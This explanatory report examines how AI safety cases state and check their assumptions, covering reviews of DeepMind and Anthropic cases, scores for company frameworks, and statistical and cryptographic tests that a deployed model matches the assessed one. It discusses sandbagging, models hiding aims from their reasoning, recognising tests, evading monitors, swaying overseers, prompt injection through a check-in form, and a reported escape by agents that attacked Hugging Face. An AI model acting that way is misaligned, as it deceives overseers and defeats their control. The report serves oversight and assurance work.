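The expiry date in the last row limits how long the hospital will assume that patients, staff habits and attackers will stay roughly the same. The date is not really an assumption itself. The hospital sets it because nobody can watch for every such change.

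The nurse's check is the hardest to observe, because a log can show that an output was on the screen for 20 seconds but not that the nurse read it. The hospital also needs a reason for the 2% threshold. If the department sees 2,000 adults a week, 2% is 40 unread outputs. If one output in 200 is dangerously wrong, and nurses skim those as often as any others, a dangerous output will go unread about every five weeks, or roughly five times over the life of the case. The hospital should decide whether it can accept that before it settles on 2%.

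All four responses can end with nurses working without the assistant. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that stopping is not always safe, as when a robot is balancing or carrying a load. A hospital that has cut its triage staff since introducing the assistant could have the same problem. The case therefore needs another assumption, missing from the original four sentences, that enough nurses are on duty to manage without the assistant.

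A safety case should also declare its assumptions about attackers and the validity of its tests, which are often left out. For example, a hospital that uses an AI assistant to decide which patients to see first may be assuming that no patient will type instructions to the AI into an online check-in form to be seen sooner. If the hospital tested the assistant on last year's records, it is also assuming that this year's patients are similar.

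### Simplifications that are true enough

Some statements in a safety case are deliberate simplifications that the authors know are false, such as treating all nurses as equally careful. Barrett and colleagues call these "felicitous falsehoods", a term from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. They are "true enough" to help people understand the system. An assumption, by contrast, may well be true, and the authors accept it so that they can continue reasoning. The question for a simplification is whether its error could change the decision.

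Barrett and colleagues want authors to mark each simplification and justify it with a side-claim, a statement about why a step in the argument is legitimate. They also ask for an assessment of how confident the authors are.

In the triage example, suppose the authors assume that every nurse catches 90% of the assistant's dangerous suggestions. With ten such suggestions a week, one gets through on average. But suppose day nurses actually see two-thirds of the patients and catch 95%, while night nurses see the rest and catch 80%. The overall average is still 90%, but dangerous suggestions may be more common at night. If eight of the ten come at night, an average of 1.7 get through each week. If all ten do, the average is 2.

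Whether the simplification is accurate enough depends on the hospital's limit. If the hospital accepts an average of two dangerous mistakes a week, because nurses working alone make about that many, even the worst case stays within the limit. The side-claim can include this reasoning, and the safety case can keep the simpler model. If the limit is 1.5, the safety case has to treat day and night separately.

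Other simplifications fail this test. For example, treating a model's means, motive and opportunity as independent can understate the risk a hundredfold, and an error that large would change most decisions.

The person who approves a system will not understand every simplification in the safety case. Barrett and colleagues suggest that decision-makers record what they do not understand and whether the decision depends on it. If it does, they should learn what they are missing, explain why they trust someone else's judgement, or delay the decision. The team rated the search for simplifications among the most valuable additions to current practice. However, they had tried it for only 12 weeks, mainly on a fictional company, and one of them had devised the method.

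### How well companies state their assumptions

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria. One criterion is whether a company clearly states the assumptions that its measures against loss of control depend on, such as that no model is sandbagging undetected, and gives reasons to believe them. Google DeepMind scored 50% and Meta 25%. Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, scored 10%, and the other four scored 0%.

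The top score did not require a list of assumptions. Google DeepMind earned it by acknowledging that such measures rest on assumptions, for instance about what a model is inclined to do, but did not state the assumptions behind any particular measure. The criterion makes up less than one percentage point of a framework's overall score, so a company could leave out its assumptions entirely with almost no effect on its ranking.

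Companies did better on some related criteria, though none did well on all of them. OpenAI scored 90% on whether its tests push a model as hard as real attackers would, while five companies scored 0%. Anthropic scored 100% and Naver 90% on how often they repeat their tests, but OpenAI scored 0%. Ten of the twelve scored 10% or less on watching for changes outside the model, such as more skilled attackers. None scored above 10% on setting measurable thresholds for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get round them.

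These scores describe public documents as they stood in 2025, so they are better evidence of what outsiders can check than of what companies know. Some are already out of date. Anthropic, for example, replaced its framework in February 2026. A framework is also a general policy, so a company might state its assumptions more fully in the safety case for a particular model.

Companies have some reason to stay vague. They don't yet know which safeguards will work on future models, so a precise promise may turn out to be the wrong one. Precise promises are also easier to enforce. Under California's SB-53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A cautious lawyer would therefore prefer a word like "appropriate" to a number. Checkable assumptions will probably remain rare unless regulators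 or customers insist on them.

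## How do reviewers examine the assumptions on paper?

Developers seldom list their assumptions, so a reviewer usually has to find them first. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes one attempt in detail. Six people each spent about a day a week for three months, or four person-months in all, on the safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They worked from published documents, apart from limited contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end.

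### Assurance 2.0, step by step

The team used Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for writing and examining safety cases. It aims for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. The review went roughly as follows:

1. After some training in the method, each reviewer read the case alone and wrote down their doubts.
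2. The team asked which decision the case supported, which system and setting it covered, and for how long.
3. They drew a model of the system, including the people and software around the AI.
4. They worked out routes by which the system could cause severe harm.
5. Two reviewers each took one branch of the argument, looked for defeaters at every step, and then criticised each other's work.
6. They tested the argument's general premises by looking for counter-examples and reading the sources that DeepMind cited.
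7. They judged how strongly the test results supported each claim.
8. They wrote "counter-cases", which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion.

A complete review would also rate confidence in the main claim. The team left this out, because too many defeaters still had no answer.

The reviewers had noticed many of the problems on first reading, and the more experienced members had noticed more. With closer contact, they could have sent the case back early and asked for the missing material instead of spending weeks reconstructing it. It is therefore hard to say how much the formal method added. Bloomfield was on the team, and nobody compared the results with those of a less structured review.

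### Why reviewers try to break the case

The team tried to show that the system was unsafe to deploy. They took this approach from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, author of *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), and describe it as a powerful way to counter confirmation bias. People who write a safety case look for reasons to think the system is safe, so they tend to notice evidence that supports this and explain away the rest. A reviewer who starts from the same point and follows the same argument may well make the same mistakes.

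Trying to break the case also guards against safety cases becoming paperwork, a danger Charles Haddon-Cave raised in his Nimrod review. It requires the reviewer to read the documents behind each claim, whereas a reviewer who only checks that every claim has a document attached will pass a case whose documents are irrelevant.

For the same reason, the team recommends that reviewers work out for themselves how the system could cause harm before they read the developer's account. The team also wants the company listed as the case's author, rather than named employees, because people are uncomfortable attacking a colleague's work.

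Reviewers also need to rank their objections, because a determined critic can find fault with any argument. The evaluator METR grades each of its objections as minor, significant or critical, and uses "critical" only for those likely to affect the main conclusion of the report under review.

### What the DeepMind case left undefined

DeepMind's safety case did not define "severe" harm. DeepMind had written in other work that society should decide which harms count as severe. The reviewers replied that, until society agrees, DeepMind has to state what scale of harm its safety case covers.

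"Internal deployment" was just as unclear. It could mean use within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. A faulty change to Android could affect billions of people, so deployment across Google calls for much stronger evidence. DeepMind also did not specify which teams would use the model, for what tasks or with what permissions.

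The case also did not include a model of the system. The reviewers drew their own, with eleven components, including the people who assign and approve tasks, the software that assembles prompts, the memory, the tools and the monitors. According to the reviewers, DeepMind's tests covered only one of the eleven components, the language model.

The other components matter because they can supply abilities the model lacks. A model might be unable to work out which checks its code will go through, but an engineer might paste that information into the prompt. The software around a model can also string together small steps that each look innocent, so the model needs less stealth. DeepMind had argued that a model lacking either stealth or situational awareness would be safe. The reviewers recommended that DeepMind show the model lacks both, since the other components might supply one of them.

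DeepMind gave a rough period of validity for the case, which it expected to cover immediate successors released within four months. However, it named no test result or change to the model that would end the case's validity sooner. This is a particular problem because DeepMind had good commercial reasons to improve the abilities whose absence made the model safe. Situational awareness makes an AI agent more useful, and so does understanding what other people know and believe, which an agent also needs in order to deceive them.

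### Oversight that DeepMind assumed would work

DeepMind's case relies on the premise that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". DeepMind labelled its support for this premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only an assertion, in a short paragraph, that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled employees.

DeepMind's comparison of AI agents with employees depends on three further assumptions:

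- Ordinary oversight has in fact prevented severe harm by insiders.
- Companies will watch AI agents at least as closely as they watch staff.
- AI agents are similar enough to people for the same checks to work.

DeepMind itself had listed reasons to doubt the last two assumptions. AI agents can act faster than people and produce more code than anyone can review, and a company may save money by watching them less.

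The CrowdStrike and Knight Capital incidents count against the first assumption, because in both cases ordinary controls failed to stop a faulty change. The assumption as written covers any human, careless or malicious, so both incidents are relevant, although DeepMind could fairly reply that they were accidents and its argument concerns deliberate sabotage. If a careless change can get through review, a saboteur could probably get a harmful one through by making it look careless.

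The reviewers also mention Société Générale, the French bank that lost €4.9 billion in 2008 after a trader hid his positions from its controls. His concealment makes the case a poor example of harm without stealth. But it still counters the reply about accidents, because an insider deliberately got around ordinary oversight and caused a loss far above the reviewers' $1 billion threshold.

### How much the test results supported

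To weigh a test result, the reviewers asked how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false:

strength of evidence = P(result | claim true) ÷ P(result | claim false).

For illustration, suppose a model that lacks situational awareness fails a certain test 90% of the time, while a model that has it fails 60% of the time, perhaps because the test also requires skill with unfamiliar tools. A failure is then 1.5 times as likely if the model lacks situational awareness, so seeing one would raise a reviewer's confidence that the model lacks it from 50% to 60%.

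Several such failures count as separate evidence only if the tests are independent. Nine of DeepMind's eleven tests of situational awareness depended on whether the model realised that it had to edit a configuration file, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. Eleven independent failures would raise the reviewer's confidence to about 99%, but three would raise it only to 77%.

They gave their own verdicts in words, because they thought any numbers would be too subjective. The scale ran from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

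| What the evidence had to support | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests measure the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does poorly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability | Weak | Weak |

The safety case depends on the last row of the table. The stealth result is weak partly because the reviewers learned much from only two of the five stealth tests. One required the model to cover its tracks, and the other required it to evade a monitoring system. A model could fail a third test, which involved breaking rules over a long task, just because it planned badly.

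The two people who did this weighing found it a useful discipline but did not find the verdicts directly useful. That seems right, since a decision-maker cannot tell from a verdict of "weak" whether to deploy. DeepMind can still learn from it that better evidence would help most in linking the tests to real use.

### Three counter-cases

The reviewers published a list of 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already raised. DeepMind had concluded that its case would hold despite those ten, but it had not estimated the remaining risk or explained why that risk was acceptable. The review added ten more defeaters and insisted that DeepMind answer the ones it had already raised.

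A long list can hide how doubts combine, and this is where counter-cases help. The reviewers wrote three.

The first objection is that DeepMind's *evaluations* were narrow and included no measure against sandbagging, and that DeepMind relied almost entirely on one kind of evidence. Other safety-critical industries would also expect design records, operating experience and formal analysis.

One objection in the counter-case on *oversight* is that DeepMind never described the oversight it relied on. Its safety case does not specify who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can step in or who can shut the model down. Another objection is that a human check is worth less if the model can influence the human. The evidence for this comes from DeepMind's own results, in which models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection.

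The last concerns *the company*. Even perfect tests of a model cannot show whether DeepMind controls changes between versions, protects its testing software from the model, and has people with the authority and competence to resist commercial pressure. DeepMind's safety case does not cover these matters, though the company may handle them well in practice.

DeepMind might fairly object that the reviewers judged its safety case as if it supported a decision to deploy, although it may have been exploratory research. The reviewers acknowledge that the case's gaps reflect the state of the field and praise DeepMind for publishing an argument clear enough to criticize.

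### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR had much more help from the developer when it reviewed two of Anthropic's sabotage risk reports, in which Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) in October and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) the following March.

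| | October 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Access | Unredacted report, draft internal review, sample test data, answers to a checklist, one staff interview | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions |
| Main disputes | The model might pursue bad aims without writing them down in its reasoning, and might recognise tests | The model might recognise tests, and Anthropic had little evidence of the limits of its abilities |
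| Changes during the review | Significant issues fell from 6 to 3, and minor ones from 17 to 9 | METR dropped 2 significant and 6 minor issues after Anthropic revised its report |
| METR's conclusion | Risk is low | Risk is very low but not negligible |

The checklist in the 2025 review shows that access to the developer can reveal problems that careful reading cannot. METR wrote down the assumptions it expected to rely on and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one. Several concerned the model's written reasoning, which is useful for catching bad intentions only if training has not taught the model to hide them. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on this reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

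METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, to check for misrepresentation. It completed only one such interview before publishing, which revealed no substantial inconsistency. It could not directly verify some of Anthropic's figures, such as the estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the new model. A determined developer could probably still have misled its reviewer.

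In 2026, METR objected to how Anthropic had ruled out certain advanced abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 staff whether better tools could, within three months, turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Five first answered that this was likely or already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, which left none of the 16 holding that view. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. In a later review of another Anthropic report, METR (2026) again questioned survey evidence, citing research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers.

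METR also noticed that Anthropic's 2026 report omitted an assumption the company had declared in 2025, and asked for it to be restored. Anthropic had said that its conclusion depended on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale, since such a developer might have weaker safeguards. Any reviewer can easily check for omissions like this by comparing a new case with the previous one.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusions, whereas the DeepMind reviewers found the case they examined unproven. But the two reviews asked different questions. METR asked whether it believed the conclusion, and it could draw on anything it knew. For example, it admits it would have been less confident in 2026 if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The DeepMind reviewers applied a harder test, which was whether the published argument justified its conclusion. The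 different verdicts therefore do not show that Anthropic's models were safer or its argument better.

Close access also has drawbacks. Anthropic could veto publication of the 2026 review, although METR reports that only the wording of one minor issue changed. METR also withdrew or downgraded some objections because of private messages from Anthropic. Readers cannot check whether those messages justified the changes, so they have to trust METR's judgement.

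### Does it help to ask for evidence in advance?

In both reviews, the reviewers spent much of their effort on information that the developer could have supplied at the start. Schmalbach (2026), in *Software Delegation Contracts*, tested a small version of the idea of supplying such information up front, using AI coding agents. A delegation contract states the task, what the agent may change, what evidence it must return and how a reviewer will judge the result.

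The experiment used ten small tasks in a toy codebase, such as fixing a login token that expired at the wrong time. Two Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and the weaker Haiku 4.5, did each task from an ordinary request and again from a contract, which gave 30 matched pairs. Four more runs added a fixed template for the agent's report, bringing the total to 64 runs. Three AI reviewers then scored every result without knowing which instructions the agent had received.

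The contracts did not improve the code. All 64 runs passed hidden tests, and no agent changed a file it should have left alone. But the reviewers' average score for the evidence was higher with contracts, rising from 3.90 to 4.73 out of 5. The score rose in 22 of the 30 pairs and fell in none. Runs with contracts used 13% more tokens (the units of text a model processes) and took 38% longer.

The agents rarely volunteered what a reviewer would want to know. None stated the known limitations of their work after an ordinary request, while 80% did under a contract. None described the remaining risks in any of the 60 paired runs, but all four did when the template had a section for them.

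This is encouraging but indirect evidence for having developers declare their assumptions. The reviewers were AI models from the same family as the agents, and they never saw the contracts. The study therefore tested whether a contract produces a fuller report, but it did not test whether a list of declared conditions helps someone check them. Because all the work was correct, Schmalbach also could not test whether fuller reports help reviewers catch bad work or instead make them too trusting.

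### What a reviewer needs from the developer

The DeepMind reviewers drew up a long list of what developers should provide. The items that bear most directly on assumptions are these:

| To check | The reviewer needs |
|---|---|
| The purpose of the case | The decision it supports, and definitions of its main terms |
| The configuration | Versions of the model and monitors, with the prompts, tools and memory |
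| The setting | Who uses the system, for which tasks and with what permissions |
| Oversight | Who can step in, sample logs, near misses, and evidence that the controls were actually running |
| The validity of the tests | Full test designs, reasons for the pass marks, and any measures against sandbagging |
| How long the case lasts | The changes or results that would end it |

They would also like to run their own tests, but they think a reviewer can do useful work without access to the model if the documents are good enough. This matters for hospitals and other deployers, who could supply most of the information in the first four rows for their own systems.

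Documents contain only what someone chose to write down, so *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) includes interview questions for each group involved, from managers to end-users. The team tried its method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and also consulted six experts. The early results were positive, although the team was testing its own design. In the invented triage example, a reviewer could ask nurses what they do when the department is busy, and they might admit to skimming the assistant's suggestions.

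### When a developer does not publish

Developers have good reason to keep some evidence private, such as details that would help an attacker get past a monitor. The DeepMind reviewers accept this, but ask developers to state that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers. Anthropic's 2026 report came close to this. It marked all five of its redactions, and METR read the hidden passages and judged that the public would not have learned much more about the risk from them.

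A dispute in September 2026 concerned a missing assessment. California's SB-53 requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May, partly to meet this requirement. In it, the company commits to assigning each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four areas, including loss of control.

OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing tiers for them, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had published assessments of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under its older Preparedness Framework, and had given Astra the highest rating,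 "critical", for cyber risk. But the Midas Project points out that the older framework does not assess loss of control.

Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had assessed that risk and kept the result private or had never assessed it. A regulator might treat the two cases very differently, but in both an outside reviewer has no argument or assumptions to check.

Publishing a framework does not settle such disputes if its wording is unclear. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project had made a similar allegation in February about an OpenAI coding model. OpenAI disputed the allegation and called the wording of its own framework ambiguous.

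By September, there had already been a real case of loss of control. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, the company missed or ignored signs that its agents had already escaped. If so, OpenAI was still relying on a central assumption about oversight when that assumption was false.

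## Is the deployed system the one that was assessed?

A reviewer should answer this question before checking anything else about a system in use, because test results apply only to the configuration that was tested. Suppose the hospital with the triage assistant ran its tests in January and the supplier replaced the model in March. The new model may be just as safe, but the January results are not good evidence of that.

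deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, turns this into a rule. A claim about how often a system fails covers one frozen configuration. If the running system stops matching it, the deployer has to withdraw the claim and switch to a fallback.

### What can change without notice

A supplier can change most parts of an AI service while its name stays the same:

- the model, which the supplier may retrain or replace
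- the model's precision, because storing its numbers in fewer bits (quantization) makes it cheaper to run
- the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions that the model receives before each request
- the tools, memory and filters around the model
- the chips and software that run it, and settings such as temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words

Some of these changes are accidents. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes how faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers in 2025. The faults went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

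A deployer who builds on another company's model therefore cannot count on freezing the assessed configuration, as Lee and colleagues point out. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider offers a model) to measure how often services change. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes came at random at that rate, about a third of services would change at least once during a six-month safety case.

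The rate of change varied widely by provider. Endpoints at Fireworks changed about twice a year, while the team found no changes at OpenAI. The team could not confirm any of the 37 changes because the providers it contacted either did not reply or would not give details, though one, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

### The configuration digest

A configuration digest is a short string of characters that identifies the system's declared configuration. The deployer lists the model version, prompts, tools, memory and resource limits in a file, and a standard program called a hash function computes the digest from it. Changing even one character of the file produces a different digest, so software can recompute the digest whenever the system starts and stop the system from running if it doesn't match the one in the safety case. deVadoss would have the platform that hosts the system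 run this check, since a deployer might be tempted to relax it.

The digest covers only what the deployer can read. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers can include the model's weights in the digest. If it rents a model, it can include only the version name that the supplier reports, so the digest will not change if the supplier compresses the model but keeps the name. deVadoss accepts that the check catches "declared mismatches only".

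The digest also changes whether someone corrects a spelling mistake in the prompt or replaces the model, so the safety case needs a rule for which changes require which tests. Whether a change also triggers new legal duties is a separate question. If an assistant keeps notes, its memory changes every day, so it makes more sense to declare what may enter the memory than to fingerprint the notes.

### Comparing the service with a reference copy

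A reviewer can check whether the live service runs the model its version name refers to by comparing it with a copy they trust. This can be a copy on the reviewer's own computer if the model is open, or the developer's official service if the model is closed and was bought through a reseller.

Reviewers need a statistical test of whether the answers from the assessed and deployed systems come from the same distribution, rather than a check that the answers are identical. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to several services and to local copies of the same models, all set to choose the most likely word every time. The answers never matched exactly, probably because of small differences in hardware and software.

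Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, gave the problem its standard form. For two answers to the same prompt, let *k* be the number of positions at which they have the same token. With *r* and *r′* as answers from the reference and *s* and *s′* as answers from the service, the test estimates

*D* = E[*k*(*r*, *r′*)] + E[*k*(*s*, *s′*)] − 2E[*k*(*r*, *s*)].

If the assessed system and the deployed service run the same model, answers match across the two groups about as often as within them, and *D* is close to zero. To see how large *D* could be by chance, the reviewer shuffles the answers between the groups many times and recalculates it each time. If the real value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, the reviewer concludes that the service differs from the assessed system, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm.

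Gao and colleagues' test used 25 prompts, with an average of ten answers to each. In simulations, it detected compressed or watermarked models at a median rate of 77.4%. In summer 2024, they applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, at less than $1 per audit, and found that 11 did not match the weights Meta had released.

Later work was less encouraging about small changes. Cai and colleagues found that the same test usually missed compression in a smaller model. In a larger model, it did no better than chance when only 20% of the answers came from the compressed version.

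Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, tried a different comparison. They sent each of 100 prompts once to the service and 100 times to the reference, and scored every answer by how predictable the reference model found its words. If the models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to rank anywhere among the reference answers. The team averaged the detection rate over every possible share of substituted answers, from none to all:

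| Hidden change | Average detection rate |
|---|---|
| Instructions to ignore safety rules | 86–90% |
| Compression to 4 bits | 39–64% |
| Compression to 8 bits | 5–13% |

These averages understate how well the test works when the supplier replaces every answer. Even so, 5% is no higher than the false-alarm rate, so the test could not detect 8-bit compression in two of the three models.

### Testing which tools a model chooses

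Tests based on wording can also raise an alarm when the model has not changed. In one of Zhu and colleagues' trials, a service omitted the space at the start of each answer, and Gao's test flagged it every time. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by recording which tool a model picks instead of how it words its answers. The model is asked to do a task, such as scheduling a meeting, and is offered several tools that would do it equally well, such as three calendars. Models have stable preferences among these tools, which the team measured with 20 such tasks, each repeated 50 times.

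The test distinguished the models in all 630 pairs of different models and raised no false alarms when it compared 36 models with themselves. In 15 trials where only the system prompt changed, it reported a different model once, while Gao's test did so ten times and Zhu's eight times.

Wang and colleagues count those alarms as errors because the model was the same. In a safety case, the alarms may be valid, since the system prompt is part of the configuration and a new one can make a system unsafe. A reviewer might therefore run both kinds of test. If the wording has changed but the choice of tools has not, the cause is more likely to be a new prompt or a formatting change than a new model. Token counts can also help, because a service that reports more input tokens than the reviewer sent has probably added hidden instructions.

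A supplier that mixes models is harder to catch. Wang and colleagues' test missed a simulated supplier that sent half of its requests to GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4o, and another that sent 60% to GPT-5.4-mini instead of GPT-5.4. A test of this size would probably also miss a problem that affected 16% of requests, as Anthropic's did at its peak.

A supplier could also train a substitute to imitate the real model's choices. When the team tried this, the substitute passed the test on tasks it had trained on but failed it on new ones, so reviewers should keep some of their test tasks secret.

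### What a pass is worth

A test that finds no difference between the assessed and deployed systems does not show that they are the same. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that the supplier has changed the model. If the test catches 77% of such changes and has a 5% false-alarm rate, a pass lowers that chance to about 6%. If the test catches the likely kind of change only 5% of the time, with the same false-alarm rate, a pass leaves the chance at 20%.

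An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the service differs from the reference by more than a set margin. The service passes only if the samples show otherwise. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) develops such tests for the same family of distance measures that Gao and colleagues used. These tests suit a safety case better because a reviewer who collects too few samples will tend to fail the service instead of passing it.

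Choosing the margin is difficult because a difference in wording is a poor measure of harm. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between their distance measure and differences in accuracy on coding tasks. A new instruction about drug doses might leave most of a model's answers unchanged and still endanger patients.

### When there is no reference copy

A hospital that rents a closed model directly from its developer can compare the model only with the model's own past behaviour, so it should record a baseline when it runs its safety tests. A baseline recorded a month later could show only whether the model had changed since then.

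In the 2025 study of 189 endpoints, the team sent each service the single letter "x" every hour and recorded the probabilities it gave for the first token of its reply. These probabilities fluctuate slightly, so the team compared averages over time. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of further training, and hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. But only 23% of the endpoints that the team could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities.

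Chauvin and colleagues (2026) detect changes to a model using only the text of its replies. Their method uses prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied, so even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie. They used five such prompts, with 50 baseline samples of each and three more at every check. In laboratory tests, the method scored a changed model higher than an unchanged one about 90% of the time. Over 23 days, it found eight lasting changes among 53 live endpoints. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, a redirect of requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger model.

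Neither method can distinguish a new model from new chips, so an alarm is a reason to question the supplier and repeat the safety tests. A supplier that recognised the monitoring prompts could also keep the old model running just to answer them.

### Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs

A cooperative supplier can offer stronger evidence, for example through *attestation*, in which the hardware produces a signed record of what it is running. The supplier loads the model into a protected area of the processor, which the supplier's staff cannot secretly alter. The chip computes a fingerprint of the weights and software there and signs it with a key from the manufacturer. The deployer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the assessed model. This also works for closed models, because a developer can publish a fingerprint without revealing the weights.

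Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown on a small Llama model. The wait for the first token grew by 9–16%. The system generated 15% fewer tokens per second when it handled one request at a time, but only 3% fewer when it handled 64 at once, which is closer to commercial use.

The reviewer now has to trust the chip maker rather than the supplier's account of what it is running. Someone also has to confirm that the published fingerprint belongs to the model that was safety-tested. Outsiders who cannot inspect the serving software will know that the same program is running, but not what it does.

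A *zero-knowledge proof* removes the need to trust the chip maker. The supplier publishes a fingerprint of the weights and attaches to each answer a mathematical proof that those weights produced it. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights, trusting only the cryptography and the software that implements it.

Generating these proofs is prohibitively slow for now. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that needs 803 seconds to prove each step of a 13-billion-parameter model, and each step produces roughly one token. Proving a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days. Even a 50-token triage suggestion would take about 11 hours, so a supplier could prove an occasional answer afterwards but not each one as it arrives.

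Karvonen and colleagues propose a cheaper check, in which the supplier shares the random seed used to sample the model's output. A reviewer with a reference copy of the model can then predict the tokens, and typically more than 98% match. This makes it hard for a dishonest supplier to substitute another model undetected, but the reviewer needs access to the weights.

### How small a change can escape

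| Method | Change it caught | Change that can escape |
|---|---|---|
| Digest of a rented service | Any edit to the deployer's own prompts or tools | Anything the supplier changes under the same version name |
| Comparing text | Most swaps between unrelated models | 8-bit compression of some models |
| Comparing tool choices | Every complete swap between different models | A different model for half of all requests |
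| Shared random seed | 4-bit compression, within 300 tokens | A temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, for one model on mixed hardware |
| Tracking probabilities | One step of ordinary further training | Small updates made with LoRA, a cheaper training method |
| Attestation or cryptographic proof | Any change to the fingerprinted weights | Changes to tools or filters outside the protected or proven part |

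A safety case can allow for changes that reviewers cannot detect. If they cannot tell whether a supplier has compressed its model to 8 bits, the developer can run the safety tests on the 8-bit version as well. If both versions pass, the case no longer depends on knowing which one is running. This will not work for every change, since nobody can test every prompt that a supplier might add. For changes that cannot be tested in advance, the deployer needs a contract that requires the supplier to report them, and some way to detect when the supplier breaks it.

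## How can an outside audit test declared use and failure rates?

A hospital can confirm that it is running the assessed configuration without knowing how often that configuration fails on its own patients. A triage assistant may do well on sprained ankles and badly on chest pain, so its overall failure rate depends on how many cases of each it handles. A reviewer therefore has to check the assumptions about both what staff use the system for and how often it fails at those tasks.

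deVadoss combines the two in a *conformance claim*. It states that a fixed configuration fails less often than a set rate, on a declared mixture of tasks, until a set expiry. For the invented triage assistant, the terms might be:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | The exact system, identified by its digest | One model version with its prompts, tools, memory and resource limits |
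| Declared mixture | The share of each kind of task | 90% routine cases, 10% hard cases |
| Failure threshold | The rate that failures must stay below | 5% |
| Certification level | The highest acceptable chance of passing a system that fails at or above the threshold | 2.5% |
| Monitoring level | The error level for checks after approval | 5% |
| Horizon | The number of tasks before the claim expires | 50,000 patients, or about six months |
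| Fallback | What happens when the claim ends | Nurses work without the assistant |

In the basic version, every failure counts the same. A hospital would want to weight failures by severity, because sending a heart attack patient to the waiting room is much worse than treating a sprained ankle as urgent. deVadoss considers this a simple extension but did not include weights in any simulations.

### At most 11 failures in 400

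To test the claim, an auditor draws 400 fresh tasks from the declared mixture and counts the failures. The system passes only if so low a count would be unlikely from a system that fails 5% of the time. For such a system, the chance of *k* or fewer failures is

P(*X* ≤ *k*) = Σ C(400, *i*) × 0.05^*i* × 0.95^(400 − *i*), summed from *i* = 0 to *k*,

where C(400, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* tasks fail. For 11 failures the chance is 1.9%, and for 12 it is 3.6%. The certification level is 2.5%, so the auditor can allow at most 11. Statisticians call the test "exact" because it uses this binomial formula directly instead of approximating it with a bell curve.

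The limit of eleven failures in 400 is a rate of 2.75%, so a system has to fail much less than 5% of the time to pass reliably. A system with a true failure rate of 2% passes 89% of audits, but one with a rate of 3.3% passes only a third of them, even though it meets the 5% threshold.

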